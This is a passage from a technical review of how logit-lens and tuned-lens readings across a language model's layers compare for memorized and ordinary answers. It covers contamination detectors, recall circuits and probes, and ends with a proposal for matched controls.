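Wrong answers provide another comparison, since a model that answers wrongly probably didn't retrieve the fact it needed. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) applied the tuned lens to five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability of the letter the model finally chose jumped at about the same layers whether the letter was right or wrong. The main difference was that wrong answers leveled off at a lower probability.

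The researchers calculated these probabilities over the answer letters alone, so a large vocabulary can't have delayed the jump. A logit margin of only 1.1 over three tied rivals gives a probability of one half. The jump is therefore better evidence of a rapid change in the logits than the idiom curves are, but it happens with or without the right answer.

Kim and colleagues also measured whether wrong answers settle later. Their table contains 85 correlations between giving a wrong answer and the layer at which the top letter stopped changing. Of these, 58 (68 percent) are below 0.3 and 81 (95 percent) are positive, although the paper's text gives 80 and 97 percent. Wrong answers tend to settle slightly later, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation, so the layer where one answer settles is weak evidence of whether the model knew it. When factual answers are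 written out in words, their tokens also emerge in a similar order whether the answer is right or wrong.

Lens readings predict whether an answer is right better when a classifier combines them across many layers. For *LLM Microscope* (2025), Liu, Jain and colleagues trained classifiers on readings from every layer, including the output token's rank and the entropy. On trivia questions, the classifiers were 73 to 78 percent accurate across six models, while always guessing the more common outcome would be 57 to 74 percent accurate. The last layer's readings mattered most, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers beat those that used only the last. The earlier layers have an advantage in this comparison because they supply dozens of readings instead of one layer's worth.

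The most informative layer also varies. *TriLens* (2026) reports how well the entropy of a single layer separates right answers from wrong ones. The best layer had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was layer 4 for one set of questions and layer 27 for two others. Even with a perfect score, entropy would identify correct answers rather than memorized ones, since a model can also reason its way to an answer or find it in the prompt.

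### Can a curve reveal one memorized answer?

A reliable sign of recall would help detect benchmark contamination, in which test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A high score on a leaked test may reflect memory more than skill. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to recognize leaked mathematics problems from each layer's probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 at the start of the answer. Their contaminated examples were problems whose text the model could complete word for word, and their clean examples came from other benchmarks.

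The detector's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 across four models, and 0.92 to 0.96 on rephrased problems. This is the best result so far for identifying single cases. The models tended to commit to a digit earlier on contaminated problems, while the evidence built up more gradually on clean ones. However, the contaminated and clean problems came from different benchmarks, so the detector could have learned differences in difficulty or typical answers.

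A further experiment avoids this issue by comparing the same problems before and after exposure. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the target problems and left the detector unchanged. The share of problems the detector flagged rose from 2.2 to 45.1 percent, and the share the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8 to 78.5 percent. Exposure seems to change the curves, but the detector still missed more than half of the problems in the training set.

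When contamination is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged 95.6 percent of contaminated problems and 5.6 percent of clean ones. If one problem in 20 were contaminated, more than half of the flagged problems would be clean.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, followed individual answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that improves on some mathematics benchmarks even after reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. They argue that this training brings out answers the model had already memorized. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterward.

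In one case, they compared two runs on a leaked question whose answer is "4". In the successful run, a first signal appeared at layer 19 of 28, faded at layers 21 and 22, and returned strongly at layer 23, where the MLP wrote "4" into the stream. In the failed run, the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still pushed toward "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered "3". Two more questions showed the same rise, dip and return, as did an example from Qwen3-8B. By contrast, in control runs on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which showed no sign of having memorized the benchmark, the answer's probability stayed negligible until the last few layers, whether the answer was right or wrong.

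In the Qwen curves, the answer drops before it becomes the top prediction, which doesn't match the pattern of promotion followed by sharpening. The dip could be another sign of recall, but it could also be typical of Qwen models, which differ from Llama and OLMo in many ways besides what they have memorized. Clean problems that the same Qwen model answers with equal confidence would be a better control.

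Interventions give better evidence that the middle layers matter. When Yan and colleagues restored the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 to their state before the reward training, accuracy on leaked questions from one benchmark fell from 98 to 86 percent. Accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly barely changed. But the original model scored 78 percent on the same leaked questions, so it could already sometimes answer many of the questions labeled "leaked".

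The two research groups also disagree about which problems are clean. Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math, a 2022 benchmark, as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. He and colleagues took clean problems from it for the same model, on the grounds that it came out later. If Minerva Math did leak, some of the detector's training labels were wrong.

### Does recall bypass ordinary computation?

We would expect similar curves for memorized and ordinary text if the model uses the same mechanism to predict both, whereas a separate mechanism for recall might leave its own pattern in the layers.

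In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) created a case in which memory and computation give different answers. They trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit addition and made 5 percent of the training sums wrong, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). The finished model added new numbers correctly and also reproduced the false sums, which it could only have memorized.

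On the false sums, the logit lens showed the first digit of the correct answer about half the time after the third layer, and the memorized digit about 10 percent of the time. After the fourth and last layer, it showed the memorized digit nearly every time and the correct one almost never. The model evidently still computed the correct answer, then overrode it in the last layer.

A second task tested whether memory depends on that computation. The researchers trained models to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and again included some false answers. A model can memorize a false answer without working out who the mentor is, but recall still relied partly on that step. When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the hidden states, the memorized answers became less probable, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions.

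Memorized answers emerge late in the addition model but early in the contaminated mathematics problems. This may be because the model has to override a rule to produce a false sum, whereas recalling a solution lets it skip a long calculation. If so, the timing of recall depends on what the model would otherwise have predicted, and no single curve would fit all memorized text, which also includes idioms such as "crying over spilt milk" that involve neither a rule to override nor a calculation to skip.

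Huang and colleagues also found that recall of natural text builds on ordinary processing. They copied internal values from a model that had memorized a passage into the twin that had never seen it. This could make the twin produce the next one or two tokens, but not the whole passage. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the twin's own attention or MLP weights did the processing. In a few lower layers the share was only about 30 percent, so these layers probably store more of the memorized information.

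*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia also learns memorized sequences mainly in its lower layers and its MLPs. In the MLPs, the paper's measure of this learning was about twice as high for memorized sequences as for control text. Memorized text may therefore leave distinctive changes in the weights even if the lens curves look ordinary.

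Starting a recitation may differ from continuing one. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied 4,047 Wikipedia passages that a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model could continue word for word. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the memorized text, then used an approximate form of activation patching to find which connections between heads and MLPs mattered at that point.

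A set of 141 connections, 0.43 percent of the total, had most of the measured effect on whether recitation began. Disrupting these connections also stopped recitation already under way, cutting accuracy on the memorized tokens from 97 to 12 percent. Disrupting a set of only 14 connections could stop a recitation in progress but had much less effect on whether one began. A lens curve averaged over a whole passage would hide this difference.

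These small circuits may not be specific to memory. In one test pair, the memorized prompt ends in "is a Pakistani field" and continues with "hockey", a likely next word in almost any text. Disrupting the circuits also stopped recitation in code and web text, but using them to start recitation there worked much less well. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the disruption may simply make other tokens more likely. The circuits also performed poorly when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the matched prompts.

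Memory could also leave a trace that reading output tokens would not reveal. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), Rupa and Andy trained linear classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of memorized passages, such as the opening of a software license, from those of paraphrases in the same style. They tested the classifiers on a passage held out from training. To account for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of classifiers that distinguished two unmemorized paraphrases. The remaining advantage averaged 35 percentage points in a small Pythia model, 19 in GPT-2 medium and 30 in Mistral-7B.

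In the small Pythia, removing the direction that the classifier used cut this advantage from 64 to 16 points at that layer, but the model kept reciting the text. The direction therefore seems to mark memorized text without being needed to produce it. It may partly reflect something other than memory, because an untrained network with random weights had an average advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 in the trained model on the same seven passages.

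### What would a fair comparison look like?

Suppose a model gives "milk" a probability of 0.9 after "crying over spilt". A good control would be a new prompt of similar length after which the model also gives "milk" a probability near 0.9, perhaps "Ann bought milk and drank the". Using the same word in both prompts matches token frequency exactly and cancels any fixed bias the lens has for that word.

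This control lets the model copy "milk" from the prompt, and copied words can appear very late in the lens readings, as "plasma" did in GPT-2. The control set should therefore include several kinds of confident prediction, some based on copying and others on grammar or common sense. The following choices address the main problems with the existing comparisons:

| Choice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
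| Match the final probability | Memorized tokens may have steeper curves only because the model is more confident |
| Match token frequency | Some lenses rank common words too high in early layers |
| Match prompt length | Short idioms give the model less context than long passages |
| Match the type of text | Code and prose differ in how predictable they are |
| Separate the first recited token from later ones | Later tokens may need little or no memory |
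| Report the median rank beside the mean | A few very badly ranked tokens can dominate the mean |
| Report the logit margin over the best rival | Steady growth in the margin can look like two stages in a probability curve |

If recall has its own two-stage pattern, the matched groups should still differ in the layer where the median rank reaches the top or the layer where the margin grows fastest. If that difference disappears, the contrast in the idiom study mostly reflected confidence. Running the same ablations on both groups would show whether memorized tokens depend more on the early MLPs.

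Matching prompts on final probability could hide part of what the researchers want to measure, because high confidence may itself be an effect of memory. The paired models of Huang and colleagues avoid this problem, since both receive the same prompt and differ only in whether they were trained on the passage. Comparing them would show everything that exposure changes in the curves, including confidence, while the matched prompts would show whether anything besides confidence distinguishes recall.

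Identifying individual cases of memorization requires a stricter test. Researchers would have to choose the detector and its threshold using one set of texts, then apply both unchanged to new kinds of text and other models, with memorized cases as rare as they are in practice.
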